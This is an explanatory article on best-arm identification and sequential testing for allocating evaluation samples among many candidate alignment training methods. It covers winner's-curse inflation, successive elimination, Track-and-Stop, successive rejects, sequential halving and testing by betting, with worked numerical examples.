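# Sequential testing and best-arm identification for allocating evaluation samples

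## Picking the best of many candidates from noisy test scores

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding which of several options has the highest average result, when each test of an option gives a single noisy result. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", an imagined row of slot machines (the arms) with different hidden payout rates. Statisticians also call the problem ranking and selection. Sequential testing is a related practice in which the analyst examines results as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence. Best-arm identification arises in drug trials, website experiments, the tuning of machine-learning systems, and the search for training methods that make language models safer.

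AI agents can now run that search faster than people can follow it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a team of agents spent 800 hours on one problem in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended) within five days, at about $22 per agent-hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set similar agents to work on ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents produced far more methods than a person could rerun to check, and the headline result for a failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models a future in which humans delegate a growing share of such research with each generation of agents. In that future, the choice among methods depends increasingly on test scores alone.

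Suppose a team has 150 candidate training methods and a safety test of 200 prompts. It trains one model with each method, and a grader marks each response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. Each method is a candidate, and each scored response is a sample. Scoring every candidate on every prompt takes 150 × 200 = 30,000 samples. A candidate's mean score is its share of safe responses, and its gap is how far its true mean falls below the best candidate's. If the best candidate's true mean is 0.75 and another's is 0.70, the other has a gap of 0.05.

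### What a score estimates

"True mean" can refer to the mean over the 200 prompts in the test or the mean over the much wider population of prompts that the model might receive in use. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi et al., 2024) defines the best method by its mean over the test prompts, which is known exactly once every method has been scored on every prompt. A safety team usually cares about the mean over the wider population, which no finite test reveals exactly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from such an unseen population, so the benchmark mean is an estimate with an error.

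The standard error gives the typical size of that error. For pass-or-fail scores with mean p on n prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a mean of 0.70 on 200 prompts, the standard error is about 0.032 and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.76, which is wide if the methods differ by two or three points. The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. The formula could also understate the error for a safety test built from variations on a few templates.

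Part of the error comes from randomness in the model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which arises from the choice of prompts in the test, from prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. Because of prediction noise, a score computed from one set of responses is only an estimate of the model's mean score, even on that same benchmark. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

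Paired comparison reduces noise without requiring more samples, by scoring two candidates on the same prompts and analysing the differences prompt by prompt. Say candidate A passes 140 of 200 prompts and candidate B passes 146. They agree on 180 prompts, B alone passes 13, and A alone passes 7. The difference in their scores is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.045 if the analysis ignores the pairing. The paired analysis, which draws only on the 20 disagreements, halves the standard error to 0.022, though the evidence that B is better is still weak. Wang's rule of thumb, from comparisons of many pairs of language models, is that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two typical models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without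 pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

### Why the top score is too high

Now suppose all 150 candidates are equally good, each with a true mean of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.032, and the team picks the one with the highest observed score. The expected maximum of n independent normal draws has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For n = 150 this is about 2.65 standard errors, and the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about the same value. The winner's expected score is therefore 0.70 + 2.65 × 0.032, or about 0.79, so it appears to have removed nearly a third of the unsafe responses even though it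 is no better than the other candidates.

The same arithmetic gives the winner's expected score for other sizes of search and test, when every candidate's true mean is 0.70:

| Candidates | 200 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| 150 | 0.786 | 0.743 |
| 1,500 | 0.809 | 0.754 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and halves when the test is four times as long. The table also shows that a research team that tries 150 worthless variations will usually report a better result than one that tries 10, so comparing their results can mislead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that researchers should report the whole procedure's expected score on fresh data, with the search included and its budget stated.

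The figure of 0.79 is pessimistic because it assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. All candidates face the same prompts, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) separate this shared error from the rest and find that, on fresh prompts, only the unshared part inflates the winner's score on average. If the results of any two candidates correlate at 0.5, the winner in the example appears to score 0.76 instead of 0.79.

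Real differences between candidates shrink the effect further, because fewer candidates then have a realistic chance of ranking first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, when it ranked 173 models. They repeatedly redrew tasks from the test and reranked the models, and estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. That is about half a standard error, far below 2.65. It still matters, because 7 of the 13 increases in the test's record score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

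### Four kinds of selection error

A team that picks a winner can make four kinds of selection error. It can choose a candidate that is not the best. It can lose score by that choice, and this loss, called the simple regret, is the best candidate's true mean minus the chosen one's. It can declare an improvement over the baseline (the model before any of the methods were applied) when there is none. It can also overstate the winner's score. A procedure that controls one of these errors may not control another.

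If two candidates have true means of 0.750 and 0.749 and 148 others have means of 0.40, separating the top two would take several hundred thousand prompts, so any practical procedure picks the wrong one almost half the time. The loss is still at most 0.001 as long as the procedure avoids the other 148. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, favoured measuring this loss, called simple regret, because counting only right and wrong choices ignores how close the chosen candidate comes to the best. A low probability of a wrong choice does still guarantee low simple regret. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) notes that this probability puts an upper limit on simple regret, and with scores between 0 and 1 the expected regret can never exceed it.

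Neither guarantee helps if every candidate is worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 0.70 and the candidates score between 0.55 and 0.65. Even if a procedure finds the best candidate with certainty and zero regret, the team should keep the baseline. This is a realistic worry. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, most first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction helped on some tasks, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. Hu and Tang also prove that if all proposals are equally harmful and a loop keeps whichever version scores higher on a fresh test, true performance drifts downwards even though every accepted change shows a gain on its test.

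Choosing any of the 150 equal candidates gives zero regret, but the winner's reported score is still 0.09 too high. If the baseline's mean is also 0.70 and the team tests the winner as though it had been the only candidate, it will declare a false improvement about 98% of the time. A confirmation sample is a set of fresh prompts on which the team scores only the chosen candidate, and only once. It removes the bias in the reported score but does not improve the choice.

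Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, relate regret to overstatement with an identity. Suppose the best candidate's true mean is 0.74, and the chosen candidate's is 0.71 but it scored 0.79. The score overstates the chosen candidate's mean by 0.08 and exceeds the best candidate's mean by 0.05. The difference, 0.03, is the regret. In their simulations of randomised experiments, taking the highest observed mean worked best for keeping regret low. Cross-fitting did better for an unbiased estimate of the winner's value when the options were similar. This method chooses on one part of the data, measures on another, and then swaps the parts. A team therefore has to decide which error matters more before it picks a method.

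### Why equal allocation wastes samples

Giving every candidate all 200 prompts uses as many samples on obvious failures as on contenders. The number of samples needed to tell a candidate from the best grows with 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. With Wang's rule of thumb for the paired standard error, a gap of 0.30 reaches 1.96 standard errors after roughly 10 prompts, a gap of 0.10 after roughly 80, and a gap of 0.02 only after about 2,000. So 200 prompts per candidate is far too many for a gap of 0.30 and far too few for a gap of 0.02.

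If 100 of the 150 candidates are as poor as that first case, the team could drop them after 20 prompts each and save 18,000 of its 30,000 samples. Dividing those samples among the other 50 candidates would give each a total of 560. If the target is the population mean, the extra samples have to go to new prompts, because asking the old 200 again reduces only prediction noise.

How much evaluation can be saved depends on the set of candidates. Zhou and colleagues measure the difficulty of a selection problem by summing 1/gap² over all candidates except the best, where the gap is how far a candidate's score falls below the best one. For 154 language models on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the sum was 966. When they removed the top model, it rose to 4,462 because the runner-up stood out less. For 205 prompts given to a single model on grade-school mathematics, it was 107,445.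 Variations on one approach tend to have similar scores, and an agent that refines its own best idea will produce many such variations.

A strategy can also concentrate its samples too heavily on the candidates that look best. Bubeck and colleagues compared equal allocation with strategies that try to collect high scores during the search, as a doctor must when treating patients during a trial. Such strategies give weak-looking candidates very few samples. In the long run, their simple regret falls only polynomially with the number of samples, while under equal allocation it falls exponentially. Sampling a poor training method harms nobody, so the only reason to give a candidate fewer samples is that those samples would be more useful elsewhere.

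### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

In the fixed-confidence setting, the team chooses an acceptable error probability in advance, say 5%, and the procedure samples until it can identify the best candidate with at most that chance of being wrong. The aim is to use as few samples as possible, but the team does not know beforehand whether that will be closer to 8,000 or 300,000. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes this as a stopping problem. If candidates are exactly tied for best, no amount of evidence can single one out, and a procedure that must do so may never stop. The usual remedy is to accept any candidate within a set tolerance of the best, say 0.02. Successive elimination and many forms of racing, which drop candidates as the evidence rules them out, are fixed-confidence methods.

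In the fixed-budget setting, the team has a set number of samples, such as the 30,000 in the example, and wants the smallest possible chance of a wrong choice when they run out. This setting suits a research group with a week of computing time. The team only has to decide how to allocate the samples, and a standard method is successive halving, which discards the worse half of the candidates after each round. The theory is less complete than for fixed confidence, though the two settings look like mirror images. *Open Problem* (2023) listed even the best achievable long-run error rate as unsettled. The practical drawback is that the procedure picks a winner after 30,000 samples whether the top two candidates differ by 0.10 or by 0.001, and it can't state the probability of error because that depends on gaps the team does not know.

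## Theory: successive elimination, racing and halving

Jamieson and Nowak's *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting* traces the best-arm problem to the 1950s. In the early 1990s, Maron and Moore's *Hoeffding Races* applied a version of it to machine learning, to find the most accurate of 95 or 189 prediction models without testing every model on every data point. Their race picks a data point at random, tests all the remaining models on it, and updates an interval around each model's average error. It drops a model once the lower end of that model's interval is above the upper end of the leader's.

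The reduction in evaluations varied widely between problems. On a robot-control problem with 95 models and 972 data points, full testing took 92,340 evaluations, while racing took 15,637 and left 6 models. On a billiards problem with the same number of models and 259 data points, full testing would have taken 24,605 evaluations, while racing took 22,095 and left 75 models. Racing avoids the most evaluations when a few models are clearly better than the rest, and almost none when all the models perform about equally. In all six problems that Maron and Moore tried, the remaining models included the one that full testing would have picked.

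Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) developed the idea as successive elimination in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. Maron and Moore had divided the allowed error probability over a known number of data points, so their race had a fixed end and usually finished with dozens of models remaining. Successive elimination can continue as long as new samples arrive, and Even-Dar and colleagues proved how many samples it needs before one candidate remains.

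### The algorithm and its guarantee

A team starts with K candidates and an allowed error probability δ, such as 0.05. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Score every remaining candidate on one new prompt.
2. After t prompts, compute each remaining candidate's mean score and the radius r(t) = √(ln(4Kt²/δ)/(2t)). Each candidate's interval is its mean plus or minus r(t).
3. Drop every candidate whose interval lies wholly below the leader's. This happens when its mean trails the leader's by more than 2r(t).
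4. Stop if one candidate remains. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Even-Dar and colleagues use a radius of the same form that is about 40% wider.

The guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the mean of t independent scores between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by r or more. The bound is 2e^(−2tr²). With the radius above, 2tr² equals ln(4Kt²/δ), so the probability is at most δ/(2Kt²).

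That covers one candidate at one moment, but the team needs every interval to be right at every moment, because a single unlucky check can remove the best candidate for good. The proof therefore uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the probability that one candidate's interval is ever wrong is at most 0.82δ/K. Over all K candidates it is at most 0.82δ, or 0.041 when δ is 0.05. The t² in the radius keeps this sum finite however long the test runs.

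Suppose every interval always contains its candidate's true mean. The top of the best candidate's interval is at or above its true mean. The bottom of the leader's interval is at or below the leader's true mean, which can't exceed the best candidate's. So the rule never drops the best candidate. The radius shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the rule eventually drops all the others.

The union bound works even if the candidates' errors are correlated, so the team can test them all on the same prompts. The prompts must still be independent draws. The team can check for eliminations after every prompt or once a day. If it has to stop early, the best candidate is among the survivors with at least 95% probability.

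The same intervals help with the other selection errors. If the race includes the baseline as a candidate and the winner's interval ends up entirely above the baseline's, the improvement is real with the same 95% probability. The winner's observed mean still tends to be higher than its true mean, but its interval already accounts for this selection bias.

### Five candidates

Suppose five candidates have true means of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and δ is 0.05. If the observed means match the true ones, a candidate with gap Δ is eliminated when Δ exceeds 2r(t), which happens at t = 2 ln(400t²)/Δ². A few rounds of substitution are enough to solve for t, which appears on both sides.

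| True mean | Gap | Samples when it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 20,700 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 4,600 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 990 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 210 |

The best candidate also takes 20,700 samples, since it stays in until the runner-up is eliminated, which brings the total to about 47,200. Giving all five candidates 20,700 samples each would take 103,500, so elimination saves more than half. These figures are typical, but the proof guarantees a candidate's elimination only once 4r(t) is below its gap, which for the runner-up means about 92,300 samples.

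A test with 200 items runs out long before this. After 200 prompts, the difference needed for an elimination is still 0.407, so even the candidate with a mean of 0.40 has only about an even chance of being eliminated. If none is eliminated, the team can conclude only that the best candidate is probably one of the five. The team needs far more samples to rank the candidates on the wider population of prompts.

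Successive elimination takes so many samples because its intervals are wide. At 20,700 samples the radius is 0.025, while the standard error of the leader's score is under 0.003, so each interval extends about nine standard errors either way. The intervals are this wide partly because the method checks after every prompt. If the team knew in advance that the smallest gap was 0.05, it could use the simplest method that Even-Dar and colleagues analyse, which gives every candidate 2 ln(2K/δ)/Δ² samples and picks the highest mean. That comes to about 4,240 samples per candidate and 21,200 in total, less than half of what successive elimination takes. The team does not know the smallest gap, and in this example not knowing it adds more samples than eliminating candidates early saves.

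Hoeffding's inequality itself is also loose, because it ignores the variance in the data. Paired comparison, which roughly halved a standard error in the earlier example, therefore brings no gain here. The difference between two scores ranges from −1 to 1, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to such differences gives the same threshold of 2r(t). Only intervals that adapt to the observed variance benefit from pairing. These include the much tighter intervals that statisticians now derive from betting arguments.

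Adding candidates, on the other hand, delays the runner-up's elimination only a little. With 150 candidates instead of five, it happens after about 23,600 samples instead of 20,700, because the number of candidates, K, appears only inside a logarithm. The team still has to sample the extra candidates until they are eliminated.

### How many samples any procedure needs

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, successive elimination needs a total number of samples of the order of

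Σ ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ²,

where the sum runs over every candidate except the best. Leaving aside the logarithm, which changes slowly, the cost is a sum of inverse squared gaps. In the example the four terms are 400, 100, 25 and 6.25, so the runner-up accounts for three quarters of the cost.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out how much better any procedure could do. A procedure with error probability δ has to be reliable whatever the true means are. It therefore can't stop until the data count strongly against every alternative set of means in which some other candidate is best. Suppose the true means are μ and the alternative is λ. A sample of candidate a then contributes, on average, d(μₐ, λₐ) units of evidence against λ. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data tell two distributions apart.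 If candidate a receives a share wₐ of the samples, the evidence per sample is the weighted sum of these divergences. The best possible shares maximise the evidence against whichever alternative is hardest to rule out:

1/T* = max over w of [min over λ of Σ wₐ d(μₐ, λₐ)].

Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the expected number of samples is at least T* times a factor that depends only on δ and equals 2.65 when δ = 0.05. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², they show that T* lies between 2σ² Σ 1/Δ² and twice that amount, where the sum includes the best candidate and assigns it the runner-up's gap. For a given variance, the sum of inverse squared gaps therefore determines the difficulty to within a factor of two.

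For the five candidates, T* is about 611 and the lower bound is roughly 1,600 samples in total. Successive elimination takes 47,200, almost thirty times as many. Nearly all of the excess comes from stopping too late, since its allocation is close to ideal. It gives the four strongest candidates 44, 44, 10 and 2% of the samples, compared with ideal shares of about 46, 45, 7 and 2%. The weakest candidate gets less than 1% in both allocations.

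The lower bound assumes that the candidates' samples are independent. Scoring candidates on the same prompts gives extra information about the differences between them, so a procedure that uses this pairing well might need fewer samples than the bound.

Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, applies the formula directly. After each sample it estimates the means, computes the ideal shares for those estimates, and samples the candidate that is furthest behind its share. It also forces extra samples of any candidate that has received fewer than about √N of the N samples so far. Without that rule, a good candidate with a few bad early scores might never be sampled again. For each rival, the algorithm compares how well the data fit the hypothesis that the leader is better with how well they fit the opposite hypothesis. It stops when the logarithm of this likelihood ratio exceeds ln(2N(K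 − 1)/δ) for every rival. As δ approaches zero, the expected number of samples divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, which no procedure can improve on. *Open Problem* therefore treats the number of samples needed in this limit as a settled question for the fixed-confidence setting.

Track-and-Stop does not yet reach this optimality at an ordinary δ of 0.05. In the five-candidate example, it would stop at around 8,600 samples, which is far fewer than successive elimination needs but still five times the lower bound. Garivier and Kaufmann report that even a lower threshold, which their proof does not cover, was too conservative in simulations.

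Those simulations allowed an error probability of 10%. With true means of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, Track-and-Stop took about 4,000 samples on average and an established racing algorithm took 9,590. When Garivier and Kaufmann kept the race but replaced its overlapping-intervals rule with a likelihood-ratio test, it took 4,516. With means of 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, the race with the likelihood-ratio test took 3,078 samples and Track-and-Stop took about 1,400. A race has to sample its last two candidates equally often, but when one leader faces several similar rivals, the leader should get more samples than any of them because its score is used in every comparison. For a team that already runs a race, a better stopping test is the easiest improvement, and it brings most of the benefit when only two candidates are close.

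### Accepting near-ties

If the runner-up in the example had a mean of 0.799 instead of 0.75, successive elimination would need about 85 million samples of each of the top two candidates. Accepting any candidate within a tolerance ε of the best avoids the need for so many samples.

Even-Dar and colleagues show that successive elimination needs only one change to find a candidate within ε of the best. It also stops when each survivor has enough samples, and then returns the one with the highest observed mean. With the radius used here, this happens when 2r(t) is at most ε. The returned candidate's true mean is then at most r(t) below its observed mean, and the best candidate's true mean is at most r(t) above its own observed mean. Because the returned candidate's observed mean is at least as high as the best candidate's, its true mean is at most 2r(t) below the best candidate's true mean.

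With five candidates and a tolerance of 0.02, no candidate needs more than about 149,000 samples, however small the gaps are. With a tolerance of 0.10, the total for the original five falls from 47,200 to 14,900. Any of the top three would then count as a success, so the team can't claim to have found the best candidate, only that its simple regret is at most 0.10 with 95% probability. For a choice among training methods, that is usually the more useful claim.

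*Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) derives a new lower bound for problems in which several candidates tie for best, and gives a modified version of Track-and-Stop that attains it. Training methods will rarely tie exactly, so a tolerance is more useful in practice.

A tolerance also lets an algorithm drop candidates more aggressively. Median elimination, also from Even-Dar and colleagues, discards the worse half of the candidates in every round, since it only needs some candidate nearly as good as the best to survive. It takes on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) samples in total, compared with (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) for equal allocation, so it avoids the logarithm of K. This matches the best possible worst-case rate, but the constants are large. For 150 candidates, a tolerance of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, median elimination takes about 766,000 samples of each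 candidate in the first round alone. Equal allocation gives the same guarantee with 43,500 samples of each in total, but that is still 6.5 million samples across all candidates, compared with 30,000 in the running example.

### Fixed budgets: UCB-E and successive rejects

For the fixed-budget setting, *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) proposes two algorithms. One of them, UCB-E, gives each candidate an index equal to its mean score so far plus a bonus of √(a/s), where s is the number of samples it has received and a is a constant that the team sets. UCB-E always samples the candidate with the highest index, and at the end it picks the candidate with the highest mean. If a = 1, a candidate with a mean of 0.72 after 25 samples has an index of 0.92, while one with a mean of 0.74 after 100 samples has an index of 0.84, so UCB-E samples the less-tested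 candidate next.

Audibert and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty with two numbers, H₁ and H₂. H₁ is the sum of 1/Δ² over all candidates, with the best candidate's gap set equal to the runner-up's. (Zhou and colleagues leave the best candidate out of the sum.) H₂ is the largest value of a candidate's rank divided by its squared gap, where the best candidate has rank 1. H₁ is always between H₂ and ln(2K) times H₂. For the five candidates, H₁ is 931 and H₂ is 800.

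With a budget of n samples and the right value of a, the probability that UCB-E picks the wrong candidate is at most 2nK exp(−(n − K)/(18H₁)). Under equal allocation, the exponent has K/Δ² in place of H₁, up to a constant, where Δ is the smallest gap. K/Δ² is 2,000 for the five candidates, and it can exceed H₁ by much more when there are many candidates with widely varying gaps.

The right value of a is about 0.7n/H₁, but the team does not know H₁. If the team overestimates H₁, the bonus is too small, and the algorithm may permanently stop sampling the best candidate after a few unlucky scores. If the team underestimates H₁, the algorithm spends too many samples on weak candidates. Audibert and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the difficulty as it runs. It did very well in their experiments, but they could not prove a guarantee for it.

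Their other algorithm, successive rejects, has nothing to tune. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases, whose lengths are fixed in advance by a formula. In each phase it samples the remaining candidates equally, then drops the one with the lowest mean. With five candidates and 7,564 samples, the first candidate dropped gets 848 samples, the second 1,060, the third 1,413, and the final two 2,120 each.

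The probability of a wrong choice is at most (K(K − 1)/2) exp(−(n − K)/(L·H₂)), where L = ½ + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K, which is close to ln K. In the proof, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the best candidate scores below a given rival at the end of a phase, and a union bound sums these chances over phases and rivals. For the five candidates, the bound reaches 5% at about 7,560 samples. The UCB-E bound has larger constants and reaches 5% only at about 300,000.

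Audibert and colleagues tested the algorithms on seven artificial problems with 4 to 30 candidates and budgets close to H₁. Successive rejects made substantially fewer errors than both equal allocation and a Hoeffding race on all seven. The version of UCB-E that estimates the difficulty did better still, even on a problem they had designed to make it fail.

They also proved a lower bound that holds even for a strategy that knows all the means but not which candidate has which. Any such strategy has an error probability of at least about exp(−cn/H₂) for some assignment of the means to the candidates, where c depends on how close the means come to 0 or 1. This left a logarithmic gap between the lower bound and the guarantee for successive rejects. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* closed the gap by raising the lower bound, as summarised in *Best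 arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bandyopadhyay, 2022). A strategy that does not know how hard the problem is therefore cannot avoid the extra logarithm.

### Sequential halving

Successive rejects needs 149 phases for 150 candidates, which is awkward when a team prefers to run evaluations in large batches. Sequential halving, or successive halving, needs only about log₂K rounds for K candidates. Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced it in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013) as the fixed-budget algorithm in a pair that needs no tuning. The team divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, it divides the samples equally among the remaining candidates, then keeps the better half, rounding up.

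For 150 candidates and 30,000 samples there are eight rounds of 3,750 samples:

| Round | Candidates | Samples per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 25 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 38 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 197 |
| 5 | 10 | 375 |
| 6 | 5 | 750 |
| 7 | 3 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 2 | 1,875 |

Each of the two finalists gets 75 times as many samples in the last round as each candidate got in the first. If every round uses new prompts, a finalist answers 4,620 in total, so a test with 200 prompts runs out during the fourth round, when 19 candidates remain.

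Suppose the best candidate has a true mean of 0.75 and the other 149 all have 0.70. After 25 prompts, a score has a standard error of about 0.09, and if the candidates' errors are independent, the best one misses the top half about 28% of the time. If it survives, it has about a 21% chance of being eliminated in the second round. From the fifth round on, it is fairly safe. Sequential halving picks the best candidate about 45% of the time overall, compared with about 14% for equal allocation with 200 prompts per candidate. Most of halving's failures happen in the first two rounds, when scores are based on the fewest prompts.

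Weak candidates make the first round much safer for the best candidate. If 100 of the other candidates had means of 0.45, they would fill most of the bottom half, and the best candidate would be eliminated in that round less than 1% of the time. A team could also reduce errors in the middle rounds by combining each candidate's earlier scores with its new ones. The usual analysis doesn't assume this and judges each round on new samples alone.

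The standard bound on the error probability of sequential halving is 3 log₂K · exp(−n/(8H₂ log₂K)). With 149 rivals at a gap of 0.05, H₂ is 60,000, and the bound for 30,000 samples is more than 20, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound would reach 5% only at about 21 million samples. Zhou and colleagues restate the UCB-E bound for language-model tests, where it is also uninformative. Even for AlpacaEval, the easiest of their data sets by H₁, the bound is still far above 1 after the algorithm has scored every method on every prompt, when the best method is known exactly. These formulas show how the error falls as the budget grows and which gaps matter, but they are too loose to estimate the error of a particular search.

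### A choice without a certificate

Tighter constants would not solve this problem, because H₁ and H₂ would still depend on the unknown gaps. In the earlier example, successive rejects had five candidates and 7,564 samples. If the runner-up's gap is 0.05, the bound is 5% and the actual chance of a wrong choice is below one in 10,000. If the gap is 0.01, the bound is about 8 and the actual chance is around 21%. Successive rejects runs the same phases in both cases and returns only the name of its chosen candidate, so the user can't tell which case applied.

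Putting the observed gaps into the formula is unsafe because the winner's inflated score tends to exaggerate its lead. This makes H₂ look too small and the choice too reliable.

Sequential halving saves samples by discarding candidates before there is enough evidence to show that they are worse. Its final round compares two candidates fairly, on 1,875 new samples each, and a team could reasonably report a confidence interval for their difference. That interval doesn't apply to the other 148 candidates, about half of which were eliminated after 25 samples each. The team could compute the intervals from successive elimination for every candidate, since these remain valid under any rule for allocating samples, but with 150 candidates their radius after 25 samples is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

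## Theory: tests and intervals that allow stopping at any time

The intervals in successive elimination are wide partly because they have to hold after every prompt. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is much narrower, but its guarantee holds only for one sample size that the team chooses before seeing any data. If the team watches the scores arrive and stops when the result looks convincing, its error rate rises above 5%. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1940s. They now have tests and intervals that allow such stopping, and these intervals are still much narrower than those in successive elimination.

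### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Suppose a new training method is exactly as good as the old one. The team scores both methods on one prompt after another. Whenever only one of them passes, it runs a two-sided 5% test on all the disagreements so far, and it declares a difference at the first significant result. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often this practice goes wrong in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). The blog post Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) reproduces their figures for win-or-lose data, with 10,000 simulated runs per entry:

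| Number of tests | False positives, 5% test | False positives, 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 17% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 23% | 5.6% |
| 150 | 26% | 6.6% |

Ten tests do little harm here because no outcome can be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements. They do more harm when each test follows a large batch of data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an example McPherson published that year, in which ten tests at the 5% level gave a false positive nearly 20% of the time. The rate keeps rising with more tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a team that keeps testing forever is certain to reject a true null hypothesis (here, that the two methods are equally good).

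*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. It also quotes a well-known "power posing" experiment's lead author, who later disavowed its conclusion. She said her team had checked the effect after about 25 subjects, then after 10 more, 7 more and 5 more, and that this had seemed like a way to save money at the time. Because checking early does save money, Ramdas and colleagues argue that researchers need methods that allow it, not just warnings against it.

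One response is to switch to Bayesian statistics. If the prior expresses what the analyst believed before seeing any data, planned looks do not affect a Bayesian analysis. But Ramdas and colleagues warn that problems quickly return with the default priors researchers often use for convenience.

### Wald's test and planned looks

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two precise hypotheses. Say the null hypothesis is that the new method wins 50% of disagreements, and the alternative is that it wins 60%. After each disagreement, the team computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. A win multiplies this ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The team accepts the alternative if the ratio rises to an upper threshold,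 and accepts the null if it falls to a lower one.

For a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, Wald's approximate thresholds are 16 and 0.21. The test then takes about 95 disagreements on average if the true win rate is 60%, and about 66 if it is 50%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 150 in either case.

Clinical trials more often use group-sequential designs, in which the protocol fixes the number and timing of the looks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* justifies looking early on ethical grounds, because patients may otherwise continue to receive a treatment that the data have already shown to be inferior. In McPherson's example, testing at the 1.07% level on each of the ten looks brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. This raises the threshold at every look from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.55.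 The O'Brien–Fleming design sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it at later looks. With five looks, it requires 4.56 standard errors at the first and only 2.04 at the last, so a trial that runs to its end loses very little power.

A team that evaluates models in a few large batches could use a group-sequential design. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that group-sequential intervals are tighter than their own. However, these designs do not support continuous monitoring, and many rely on a normal approximation.

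### Testing by betting

A more flexible approach treats a test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each sample it chooses a bet, and the result multiplies its wealth by a nonnegative factor. The expected value of this factor must be at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The team rejects the null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed probability of a false positive. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

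Suppose the null hypothesis is that the new method is no better than the old one, and the team stakes 20% of its wealth on the new method before each prompt. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.2 if only the new method passes, by 0.8 if only the old method passes, and by 1 if both pass or both fail. When the methods are equally good, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected factor is exactly 1. When the new method is worse, it is below 1.

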